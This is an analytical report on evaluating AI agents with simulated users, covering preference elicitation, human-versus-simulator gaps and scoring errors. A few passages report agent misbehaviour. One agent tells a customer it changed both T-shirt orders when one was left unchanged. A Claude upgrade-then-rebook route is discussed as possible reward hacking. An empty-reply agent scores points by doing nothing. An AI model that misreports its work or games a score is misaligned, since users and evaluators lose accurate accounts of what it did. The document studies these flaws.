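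A rater model checks whether the agent carried out the required operations and whether it got each personal detail right. A task counts as a success only if everything is correct. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first. It completed 91.6% of the operations and got 76.3% of the inferable details right, but only 51.3% of those it had to ask about. It succeeded on 47.7% of tasks.

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same success rate, 36.2%, much like the two invented agents in the table above. Kimi completed more of the operations (85.8% against 78.6%), while Gemini elicited more of the details that only the user could supply (23.9% against 15.9%). A developer might well prefer one of them for a particular job, but couldn't choose between them by success rate alone.

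Some correct answers were lucky guesses here too. Kimi got 39.3% of the ask-only details right but elicited only 15.9% of them. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, so the gap is approximate. It is still striking, because the task writers tried to choose values that differed from the apps' defaults.

In 11 tasks, the user's request contradicts a habit in the log, as when someone who normally takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one. To get these tasks right, the agent has to follow the request rather than the preference it would infer from the log. On average, agents got fewer personal details right on these tasks than on the whole benchmark. An agent that is good at spotting habits could do badly here if it relies on them too much.

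### Preferences that change or don't exist yet

The designs above mostly treat a preference as something the user already has. *ACCORD* (August 2026), a shopping and travel benchmark, adds preferences that are flexible, unavailable or triggered during the conversation. The agent earns partial credit when it fails to meet a flexible preference. When a preference is unavailable, such as a colour that is out of stock, the simulator gives a second choice only after the agent reports the problem, and the agent earns full credit for meeting that choice. A triggered preference forms when the agent mentions a feature. For example, a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes may want them after seeing a pair described, but a general question about other wishes won't reveal this.

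Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the five agents tested. With the standard prompt, it satisfied every preference in about 26% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. Its scores by type were:

| | Ordinary hidden | Flexible | Unavailable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Travel | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The scoring method partly explains the high scores for flexible preferences. If an agent still earned half a point for each preference it missed, it could miss 14% of them and score 0.93.

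DeepSeek-V3.2 satisfied many shopping preferences without asking about them. Its median number of messages to the user was zero, so it asked nothing in at least half of its completed runs. It scored 0.71 on ordinary hidden preferences. Even if every run with a message had earned full marks, the runs without one would have averaged roughly 0.4. Presumably many products have the wanted features anyway, so an agent can satisfy a hidden preference without finding out about it.

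*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) starts from the observation that people often can't say what they want when asked. Its simulated shopper begins with a few preferences and forms the others only with suitable help. A question is enough for price, but the shopper has to see examples for a matter of taste, and the agent has to explain technical differences, such as that between viscose and lyocell fabric. In a supporting study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. The sample was small, and a preference stated once may not last, but the study shows that asking isn't always enough.

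In the benchmark, the agent has up to five turns with the shopper and then recommends five items. The shopper chooses one using only the preferences formed so far, and the agent scores if the choice is the target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly. An agent can therefore find the right item and still fail because the shopper doesn't recognise it. In June 2026, GPT-5.2 included the target garment in 65% of its reports, but the shopper picked it in only 56%. That was the best result for any agent in clothes, films or books. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but their median number of explanations was zero.

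### Controls that isolate inference

Guessing, waiting and knowing the policy can all raise a score, so a benchmark needs extra runs to measure how much of the score comes from inferring preferences.

When Saracay and colleagues disclosed every preference at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3%, compared with 27.6% in conversation, so searching the catalogue was not its main difficulty. They also tried a shopper who could answer any question about any feature. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with that shopper and 27.7% with one who sometimes needed examples or explanations. A benchmark with only all-knowing users would not have shown this second drop.

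Full disclosure can also change the order of agents. GPT-4.1-mini averaged about 40% with every preference disclosed, far behind Sonnet, but led it by 36% to 28% in conversation. This is partly because, with full disclosure, GPT-4.1-mini often kept searching films or books without finishing. The disclosed run is therefore not always an upper limit, and a developer should check why an agent failed it.

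Tsaknakis and colleagues ran a milder version, in which the simulated user could comment on draft summaries instead of only answering questions. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent summaries rose from 64% to 100%, so the model could evidently follow the user's preferences once the user had made them clear.

A run with an agent that asks nothing shows how many points are available without elicitation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, scored agents on ten everyday tasks per user, each worth up to one point. A silent agent earned 6.29 points, and one that asked about every permitted unknown earned 7.26. More than six of the ten points were available without a single question, and asking could add only about one more. With a silent run and a disclosed run, a developer can calculate how much of the possible gain an agent achieved:

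share of the gain = (score − silent score) / (disclosed score − silent score)

If we treat the agent that asked everything as fully informed, an agent with 6.5 points has 65% of the total but only 22% of the gain.

Another control gives several users the same opening message but different hidden preferences. Suppose two travellers both write "find me a hotel", but one needs a quiet room and the other wants to be above the bars. An agent that always makes the same booking can satisfy at most one of them, so an agent that satisfies both has probably learned something from the conversation. Tsaknakis and colleagues come closest to this with a game of 20 Questions, in which every game opens the same way but the hidden object is one of 20, so an agent that always guesses the same object can be right only 5% of the time. The main preference benchmarks are not built around such pairs.

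For any of these controls to work, the user's hints have to be clear enough to reveal the preference. Otherwise, an agent could fail because of the simulator. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark about how users like an agent to interact with them, two annotators read 112 simulated sessions and judged that the user's reactions revealed the preference in 99.3% of them.

As a last control, Wang and colleagues deduct points for each question, both for the user's effort and for disclosing personal information. The agent that asked everything averaged 13.5 questions per user, and 73% of them brought no benefit within the ten tasks. The deductions lowered its score from 7.26 to 4.92, well below the silent agent's 6.29. A more selective method scored 6.76. These results depend on the size of the deductions, which the experimenters chose. Asking everything gained about 0.97 points before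 deductions and lost 2.35 to them, so if the deductions had been about two-fifths as large, it would have tied with the silent agent.

The score also depends on the period over which a benchmark counts the benefit. In an example from the same paper, asking about a seat preference subtracts 0.15, and the answer adds 0.05 to each later booking. A benchmark that scored only one booking would penalise the question, although the gains offset the 0.15 after three bookings and exceed it after four.

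Ning and colleagues don't penalize questions, but they report the share of an agent's requests that obtained necessary new information. When they added a phase for questions before each task, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, above Opus 5's 47.7% without that phase, but the share of useful requests fell from 60% to 43%. Sonnet sent 1.13 more messages with questions per task, so the phase was a net improvement unless each extra message was as bad for the user as losing about 13 percentage points of success. The results show that an instruction to ask questions can matter as much as the choice of model. They don't show which model is better at asking, because the researchers didn't give Opus the same phase.

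The benchmarks use these controls as follows:

| | All preferences disclosed | Agent that asks nothing | Same opening, different hidden answers | Treatment of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | no | no | no | no charge, limit of 30 actions |
| Qian and colleagues | no | no | no | optional charge, set to zero |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | partly, through comments on drafts | no | in 20 Questions | no charge, turns reported |
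| Ning and colleagues | no | no | no | no charge, useful share reported |
| *ACCORD* | no | no | no | no charge, limit of 20 turns |
| Saracay and colleagues | yes | only simple search baselines | no | no charge, limit of 20 questions |
| Wang and colleagues | nearly, by asking everything | yes | no | charge for each question |

### What questions cost real people

People tolerate many questions, at least when the questions are quick. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people looked for a target product using a system that asked them questions about it. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), participants answered an average of 15 questions per item,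 taking a median of five seconds over each, and 71.4% said they would answer between 10 and 20. These participants had agreed to take part in a study and had a set item to find. Someone booking a hotel in a hurry may be less patient, especially with questions that take more than five seconds to answer.

Real people's answers are also less reliable than simulated ones. In the study by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 12% to 17% of answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. The simulated user of Tsaknakis and colleagues answers truthfully, so an agent that takes every answer literally would do better with it than with these people, and an agent that checks for contradictions would score no higher for doing so.

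The quality of the questions seems to matter more than a simple count suggests. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm and could be worse than not asking at all. A fixed penalty per question treats helpful and irritating questions alike, so it can misjudge both an agent that asks a few bad questions and one that asks many good ones.

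A less obvious drawback of questions is that they can make people check replies less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. Each person saw three prepared replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were particularly likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

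The replies in that group also matched the preferences people had just given, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more personal answer. Participants didn't have to live in the apartment, either. Still, the result complicates ranking agents by satisfaction, because an agent can gain approval by asking about preferences while failing to obey an explicit instruction.

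## Experiments that swap people for the simulator and keep the agent fixed

Researchers can measure how a simulator affects an agent's score by giving one agent the same tasks twice, first with a language model as the customer and then with a person. If the scores differ by more than chance, the customer is the reason. Two teams did this with τ-bench in 2026. Both found that the agent did better on average with simulated customers than with people, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which people and which simulator they compared.

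### GPT-4o as a shop assistant

Seshadri and colleagues used the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They ran all 115 tasks five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each of the six groups. They also removed customers' names and personality cues, such as a line calling the customer detail-oriented, so that nobody would be playing a character.

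The participants lived in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria and were grouped by country, dialect and age. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the other had 22. Each person did four of the 18 tasks, two from the harder half and two from the easier half. A typical task was to switch a desk lamp order to the cheapest lamp available and have the difference put on a gift card. Participants read the task and then chatted with the agent in their own words, and τ-bench's usual program scored the outcome.

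The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, about 5 points below its simulated success rate of 50% on the 18 tasks. The simulated rate was 50% because the six groups are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. The calibration error was larger, at 15.1 points, because overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out in that measure.

| Participants | Success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
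| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average almost exactly matched the result for speakers of Standard American English, but overstated success for speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 11 points. The dialect gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty; the odds of success were about 1.8 times higher for Standard American English speakers. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), but the second figure comes from the group of 22. The differences between countries could easily be due to chance.

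It's less clear that dialect itself caused the gap. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so any other difference between the two groups could have contributed. The two groups' messages were about equally long. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with the Black speakers and 25.2% of those with the White speakers, which would fit misunderstandings on either side. *Real or Robotic?* (2026) compared 100,000 pairs of real and simulated chats and found that simulators best imitated people who already wrote like the model. That may be why the simulator was a better stand-in for one group here, though neither study tested this.

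The calibration errors for small groups are also somewhat unreliable. Forty people doing four tasks each produce only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so chance alone can easily move a success rate by 8 or 9 points. Even a perfect simulator would therefore show a calibration error of roughly 7 points, so the difference between Kenya and India means very little.

The agent's success rate also varied with the choice of simulator. On all 115 tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each simulator was run only three times, with standard deviations of up to 3.5 points, so only the Sonnet 4.5 result is clearly different from the lowest. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the published tasks in training. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't tell which. The 8.9-point spread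 between simulators is wider than the overall gap between simulated and American customers on the smaller set of tasks.

### Does the simulator misjudge hard tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. On the three tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time. On the three tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with US participants 39.0% of the time.

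Some of this pattern is regression to the mean, which comes from sorting tasks by only five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time and then seems easier on a second attempt.

The size of the effect depends on the true success rates of all the tasks, which nobody knows. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7. The full benchmark has more easy tasks than hard ones, since the agent succeeded on about 68% of it with GPT-4o as the customer. A spread with that average gives about (k + 1.36)/7 instead.

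| Simulated successes | Simulated rate | Expected on fresh runs, even spread | Expected on fresh runs, mostly easy tasks | Actual rate with US participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% | 19% | 30.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean could therefore account for between half and two thirds of the gap on the hardest tasks. It explains almost none of the gap on the moderate tasks, and if most of the benchmark's tasks are easy, it would have slightly reduced that gap.

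Each group has only three tasks, so its true rate also depends on which tasks happened to fall in it. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation from this source is 7 or 8 points for the 0% group and about 10 points for the 60% group. The gaps left after allowing for regression are 1.4 to 2.4 times that size. These were also the two largest gaps among the six groups. The finding is suggestive, particularly for moderate tasks, but it would need more tasks to be convincing.

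The published averages better support a simpler conclusion, that the simulator seems to have overstated success across most of the range of difficulty. The average gap between US participants and the simulator was −4.8 points, and the average absolute gap was 15.1. If each group had about the same number of conversations, the positive gaps, where people did better, add up to about 31 points across the six groups, and the 0% group accounts for practically all of that. This implies that US participants did no better than the simulator in any other group, even though regression to the mean should have put them above it in the 20% and 40% groups.

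The researchers later reran the 18 tasks with a simulator told to be less polite, and 11 of them moved to a different difficulty group. They took this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But five runs are too few to say how difficult a task is. If the tasks' true success rates were evenly spread, about 11 would change groups on a second set of five runs with the same prompt.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

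Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran a broader experiment on all 165 τ-bench tasks, covering both the shop and the airline, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They collected three human conversations per task from a total of 451 participants living in the US. The same agent also attempted the tasks with 31 simulators, of which 27 were general-purpose models and four were trained specifically to imitate users or characters.

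The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher rate, up to 77.8%. With 495 human conversations, chance moves the human figure by only 2 or 3 points, so it doesn't explain a 14-point gap, although the highest of 31 results overstates the gap for a typical simulator. The human rate isn't comparable to the 45.2% in the first study because the agents and the mix of tasks were different.

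The way the researchers selected human conversations may have narrowed the gap. They used a language model to check whether participants had followed their role and answered the survey carefully, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a test on 51 conversations, this check rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. It is reasonable to exclude participants who ignored the assigned task, since they weren't behaving like customers. But if the check also removed people who were just confused or curt, the true human success rate is probably below 63.6%.

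Zhou and colleagues counted words and patterns in the customers' messages to see how the simulators behaved differently:

| | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages switching to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
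| Share of words in the first two messages, on 50 tasks | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini) |

In one task, a person returning an air purifier replied with only a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same questions in full, polite sentences and finished in three. The difference in front-loading can be larger than the table shows. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reuses these human conversations and compares them with those of a default simulator. The simulator's opening messages averaged 72 words, compared with 20 for people.

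Human and simulated customers also reacted differently when something went wrong. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, a person replied tersely and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised for its own uncertainty and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said didn't match the trip. The counts are weaker evidence than these examples because they cover all of a customer's messages, not just those after an error. On 50 tasks, people and GPT-5-mini both used emotional language in 1.3% of messages.

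Zhou and colleagues argue that cooperative simulators create an "easy mode" that inflates success. This is plausible, because an agent that receives every detail at once has fewer chances to go wrong. Their experiment can't show which behaviour matters most, since the simulators differed from people in many ways. The first study suggests that simulators can inflate success without writing longer messages. Its simulated customers wrote about as much per message as its participants (13 words against 11 to 15, depending on the group), but still overstated success for most groups. They were also twice as likely to be polite.

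### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, called the User-Sim Index:

index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − calibration error) + 100(1 − rating error)] / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulator matches people in its communication style, the information it gives, the way it clarifies things and its reactions to errors. The calibration error is written as a fraction here, so 12 percentage points is 0.12. The rating error is the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's.

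Each D score averages several behaviours. If a behaviour occurs at rate M with the simulator and H with people, its score is:

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A behavior scores 100 when GPT-4o and people show it at equal rates. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. Polite messages made up 49.0% of GPT-4o's and 15.3% of people's, for a score of 48.

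DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, at 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with each other, so even the best simulator scored well below the human level. Generally capable models did not always score high, and Claude Opus 4 scored about 59.

The index summarizes reasonably well how closely a simulator resembles people, but it is a poor guide to whether a benchmark's scores are right. Calibration makes up only a sixth of the index, so a simulator that inflated an agent's success by 30 points would lose 5 points. The index also compares averages, so a simulator whose customers were all moderately polite could match a mix of very polite and very rude people. The paper's two results tables give different calibration errors for the same simulators (17 and 33 points for GPT-5.1, for example), so it's unwise to read much into small differences in calibration.

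Human groups also differed from each other on calibration, by 8.1 points in the fuller of the two tables. Several simulators in that table had errors of 8 to 10 points, so on this measure they matched one group of people about as closely as another group did. The first study lacks this comparison between human groups.

The agent did better with the other simulators than with people, but worse with all four specialised ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to the specialised models' limited ability to follow complex instructions, so the results may not be a sign of realism. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

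They also point to the specialised simulators' low scores on the index, but one of them, CoSER-8B, scored about 67, higher than roughly half of the general-purpose models. A better test would be to read the failed conversations and count how often the simulator had forgotten its task. Still, the explanation is probably right for the worst of the four, and that is a problem for anyone trying to fix inflated scores by making simulated customers more difficult. An agent's success rate can fall to the human level because the customers have become realistic or because they have become incompetent, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

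### Smaller comparisons

One experiment found much closer agreement. Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme (2025), in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*, tested an agent that answers a question by messaging colleagues who hold different documents. In 100 tasks, a person replaced one of the simulated colleagues. The agent averaged 50 out of 100 for correct answers with the person and 44 in the full simulation, and the conversations averaged 10.0 and 9.3 messages respectively. Each answer could score only 0, 50 or 100, so a 6-point difference over 100 tasks could easily be due to chance.

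This supports using simulators in jobs of that kind, but the person's role was narrow. Participants looked up facts in documents and replied as respectful colleagues. They had no preferences for the agent to discover, and all the other colleagues were still simulated. A language model can plausibly stand in for someone who reads out a table more easily than for someone who is annoyed about a refund.

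*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 human conversations with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals, gifts and learning. The simulated users wrote nearly five times as much per turn as people did. They gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, and almost always promised to follow the assistant's advice. Yet GPT-4o rated the assistant's suggestions as highly useful in 98.5% of human conversations and 99.5% of simulated ones.

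Nearly every conversation got the top rating, which left no room for a difference to appear, so the ratings don't show that unrealistic behaviour has no effect on results. Wang, Geng and colleagues also didn't keep the assistant fixed. People talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models, so differences between the assistants could have hidden a difference between the users.

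### Which agents might change places

People talked to only one agent in each τ-bench study, so neither study provides a human ranking of agents to compare with a simulated one. Zhou and colleagues also tested five of their simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators ranked in almost the same order on the index as with the first agent. However, this ranks simulators rather than agents, and no people talked to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

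The studies give some idea of where rankings could reverse. GPT-5.2 scored about 14 points lower with people than with its most favourable simulator. A rival that lost only 5 points would overtake it with people if the rival had trailed by less than 9 points in simulation. A large lead in simulation is therefore fairly safe, unless the leader's score drops far more than its rival's.

The reasons for failure suggest which agents would lose most from the swap. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. The agent was solely responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. The customer was solely responsible for 40.0% of the failures in the simulated group and 62.2% in the human group, typically because they misunderstood something or carried out only part of the task.

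Now imagine two improved versions of their agent. Agent A makes half as many mistakes of its own. Agent B prevents half of the failures that customers would have caused, perhaps by summarising the request and asking whether anything is missing. If we apply the shares above to the overall failure rates, the results would be:

| | With simulated customers | With US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 50% | 45% |
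| Agent A | 62% | 52% |
| Agent B | 60% | 62% |

A scores slightly higher with the simulator, but B scores 10 points higher with people. Both agents are hypothetical, and shares from 45 conversations are rough. Still, the example suggests that testing with simulated customers probably overrates agents that carry out clear requests accurately and underrates agents that notice when a request is unclear or incomplete. Dialect could have a similar effect, since an agent that understands all customers equally well would not score higher for it with a simulator that resembles only some of them.

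This example may overstate the problem, because the participants were acting out tasks that someone else had written. A person can easily overlook an instruction about a gift card on a task sheet, but is less likely to forget that they want their own money back. Real customers probably cause fewer failures of this sort, though they may be less patient and less clear about what they want than someone with a script.

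*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* comes closest to testing the idea with people. The researchers trained two versions of one agent, Gemma 4, on successful customer-service conversations. One version learned only from conversations with the default simulator, and the other from a mixture that included more varied simulated customers, such as distracted or sceptical ones. 36 people then had 239 conversations with the two versions, without knowing which was which. The success rate was 29.5% for the first version and 36.4% for the second. People reported unwanted actions in 18.6% of conversations with the first version and 10.2% with the second.

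This would be expected if practising only with cooperative customers leaves an agent less prepared for people, but the evidence is weak. With about 120 conversations per version, the 7-point difference in success has a 95% interval from about −5 to 19 points, and the reduction in unwanted actions is only borderline significant. The second version also took slightly more turns (15.2 against 13.5), so a benchmark that penalised long conversations might have favoured the first.

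## Automatic scores compared with users' own verdicts on the same conversations

Replacing a simulated customer with a person changes the conversation, but researchers can also test a benchmark by comparing its automatic scores with users' own verdicts on the same conversations. Zhou and colleagues could do this with τ-bench because their participants filled in a survey after talking to the agent. Each of the 495 human conversations therefore has both a score from the program that compares the result with an answer key and a verdict from the person who played the customer.

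The automatic scores barely agree with users' own verdicts. Participants called the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward and in 67% of those that earned full reward (they called the rest unsuccessful or only partly successful). Their answers about efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again also hardly differed between the two groups of conversations.

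### Where a correct refusal belongs

The survey's question about success had five possible answers:

- no, because of a policy issue that the agent clearly explained
- no, the task failed
- partly
- yes
- fully, beyond expectations

The first answer is for requests such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that refuses earns the same reward of 1 as an agent that books a complicated trip without a mistake. Agents earned full reward in 81% of the conversations that participants put in this category.

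A binary reward fits these cases badly. The customer leaves without what they came for, which a score of 1 doesn't show, but a score of 0 would penalize the agent for the airline's rule.

Refusals may also explain part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether the 33% includes them. If it does, their other figures imply about 75 refusals, of which about 60 received full reward. More than half of the apparent disagreements over full-reward conversations would then be cases where the customer thought the agent had rightly refused and the program scored the refusal as correct. Without the refusals, participants would have reported success in roughly 83% of full-reward conversations and 77% of zero-reward ones, which is a difference in the expected direction but still a very small one.

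### The answer key may be wrong

The agent may have helped the user in many of the zero-reward conversations, and the answer key may have been wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked every airline and shop task by hand. In one shop task, the key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the key accepted a new booking with no checked bags but rejected one with three free bags, although both followed the rules. They estimated that such errors limit the highest achievable score to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. Many instructions were also too vague, 31 of 50 for the airline and 53 of 115 for the shop. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the key would accept only one of them.

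Other audits also found that the airline half of the benchmark has more faulty tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and Princeton now uses the remaining 26 for its main results. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, has since corrected tasks in both halves. Some of the corrections came from Anthropic, whose own models are ranked on the benchmark.

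Participants reported success in about 127 conversations that received zero reward, and wrong answer keys probably can't account for all of them. The two ceilings imply that about 24 of the 165 tasks were unwinnable, or about 73 conversations at three per task. Even if the agent had served the customer perfectly in all 73, more than 50 of the reported successes would need another explanation. The vague instructions may explain some of them, since a customer who doesn't mind which card the agent charges will be happy with either.

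The scoring can also be too generous. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, because doing nothing counts as correct whenever policy forbids the request, even though no customer would call an empty reply a success. Real agents that give up easily also earn points this way, while those that try too hard and make a forbidden change do not.

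### The customer may be wrong

A role-player knows what the task sheet asks for but doesn't have the answer key. If the agent reports that it has changed both orders, the role-player would naturally thank it and leave. Participants could partly check the agent's word because the chat window displayed some of its reasoning and tool calls, but they would have had to read these closely to notice that one order was missing.

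Bodhwani and colleagues describe a conversation in which this happened with a simulated customer. The customer, Yusuf Rossi, wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck polyester shirt. The agent checked his identity, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes, but it had left a pending order unmodified, and the reward was zero. The customer ended the conversation satisfied, and the human panel that read the transcript gave it 5.5 out of 7.

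People make the same mistake about their own conversations when the error is hard to see. In a maths problem from the tutoring study by Dou and colleagues, 11 players each pass a ball three times to every other player. The tutor correctly works out that each player makes 30 passes, then congratulates the student on a total of 165, when the correct total is 330. The conversation still got a human rating of 10 out of 10. Bodhwani and colleagues found a wrong final answer in 12 of the 31 tutoring conversations that people had rated 8 or higher.

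Both readings of the τ-bench disagreement are therefore partly right, but nobody knows how much of the disagreement each explains. One way to find out would be to show participants the final state of their order, which real customers eventually learn, and ask again whether the agent succeeded. Until somebody runs that experiment, low agreement between rewards and verdicts is evidence that at least one of them is unreliable, but neither can be treated as the truth.

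### A customer who gets a new flight and an agent that gets a zero

An automatic score can differ from a user's verdict even when both are based on correct facts. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later than booked. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the correct response under the benchmark is to refuse.

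The policy lets any passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy, and allows flight changes in the higher classes. Opus 4.5 therefore upgraded the ticket first and then moved the flights. The program scored this as a failure because the database no longer matched the answer key.

For a customer who needs the later flight and can afford the upgrade, this is clearly better help than a refusal. Anthropic calls the route legitimate, and each step complies with the written policy. But the upgrade costs the customer more, and an airline might object that it sells basic economy cheaply because people can't change it. Anthropic concedes that in other contexts such a workaround could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in an unintended way. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting its model's failure as ingenuity.

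I would not be surprising for the airline, the customer and the key to give three different scores here.

On a set of 50 airline tasks, one case like this changes an agent's score by two percentage points, so an agent that refused could rank above a slightly better one.

### Models as raters

Some benchmarks replace the scoring program with a rater model, which can recognise a solution that isn't in the answer key. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same conversations and survey as their participants. Its ratings of how the conversation felt were too favourable. It rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for being human-like, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to reuse it, on a five-point scale.

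GPT-5.1's average score for task success was slightly lower than the participants', by 0.15 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it underestimates success, but it could equally have detected failures that the participants missed. The average also depends on the number assigned to a correct refusal, which doesn't fit naturally on a scale from failure to success.

A rater model's verdicts depend heavily on the information it is given. Bodhwani and colleagues used two kinds of rater on about 3,700 customer-service conversations, of which 40.2% had failed. One kind read only the visible messages and judged how the conversation felt. Of the conversations it approved, 32.7% had failed. The figure was 20.0% for the other kind, which also read the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and prioritized policy and whether the agent had resolved the task. Even with the full record, this second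 kind gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

The usual way to validate a rater, comparing it with people, would not have revealed a problem with the first kind. On the 150 conversations that the human panel read, two such raters' scores had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the panel's satisfaction scores, about as high as the panel members' correlations with each other. But the panel's own scores barely predicted success. The panel had instructions to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics, so people who were trying to spot failures might have done better.

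Averaging the scores from four models didn't help with closely matched agents. The error rate on close pairs stayed at 31% because the models tended to rank the same pairs in the wrong order. The only thing that helped was declining to rank two agents when the gap between their scores was within the noise. This cut the error rate to 14.8% but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

Another approach is to train the simulator to rate the agent as its user would. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained models on about 130,000 logged conversations between people and ChatGPT. Before writing each reply, the simulator privately writes down what the user thinks of the last answer, including a rating from 1 to 5. On conversations held back from training, the correlation with the reference ratings rose modestly compared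 with a prompted model of the same size:

| Size of simulator (parameters) | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 12 billion | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 27 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 |

This test used reference ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from the logs, not ratings from the users themselves. This may be why a prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.49. Naous and colleagues also report that their simulators agreed better with human judgements than prompted models of the same size did. That is useful for predicting satisfaction, but they restricted the simulated thoughts to things a user could observe, so a perfect simulator of this kind would also have predicted satisfaction with the T-shirt agent.

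### When a scoring error changes the order

Equal leniency towards every agent leaves the ranking alone, but errors in pass-or-fail scoring are a little more complicated. Let T be an agent's true success rate, α the share of its failures that the scorer passes, and β the share of its successes that the scorer fails. The measured success rate is:

measured rate = (1 − β)T + α(1 − T) = α + (1 − α − β)T

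If α and β are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, a better agent always has a higher expected score. The errors only squeeze the scores together. If they differ between agents, the order can reverse. In this example the scorer always passes 10% of failures:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Scorer fails 30% of both agents' successes | 58% | 52% |
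| Scorer fails 30% of A's successes and 10% of B's | 58% | 66% |

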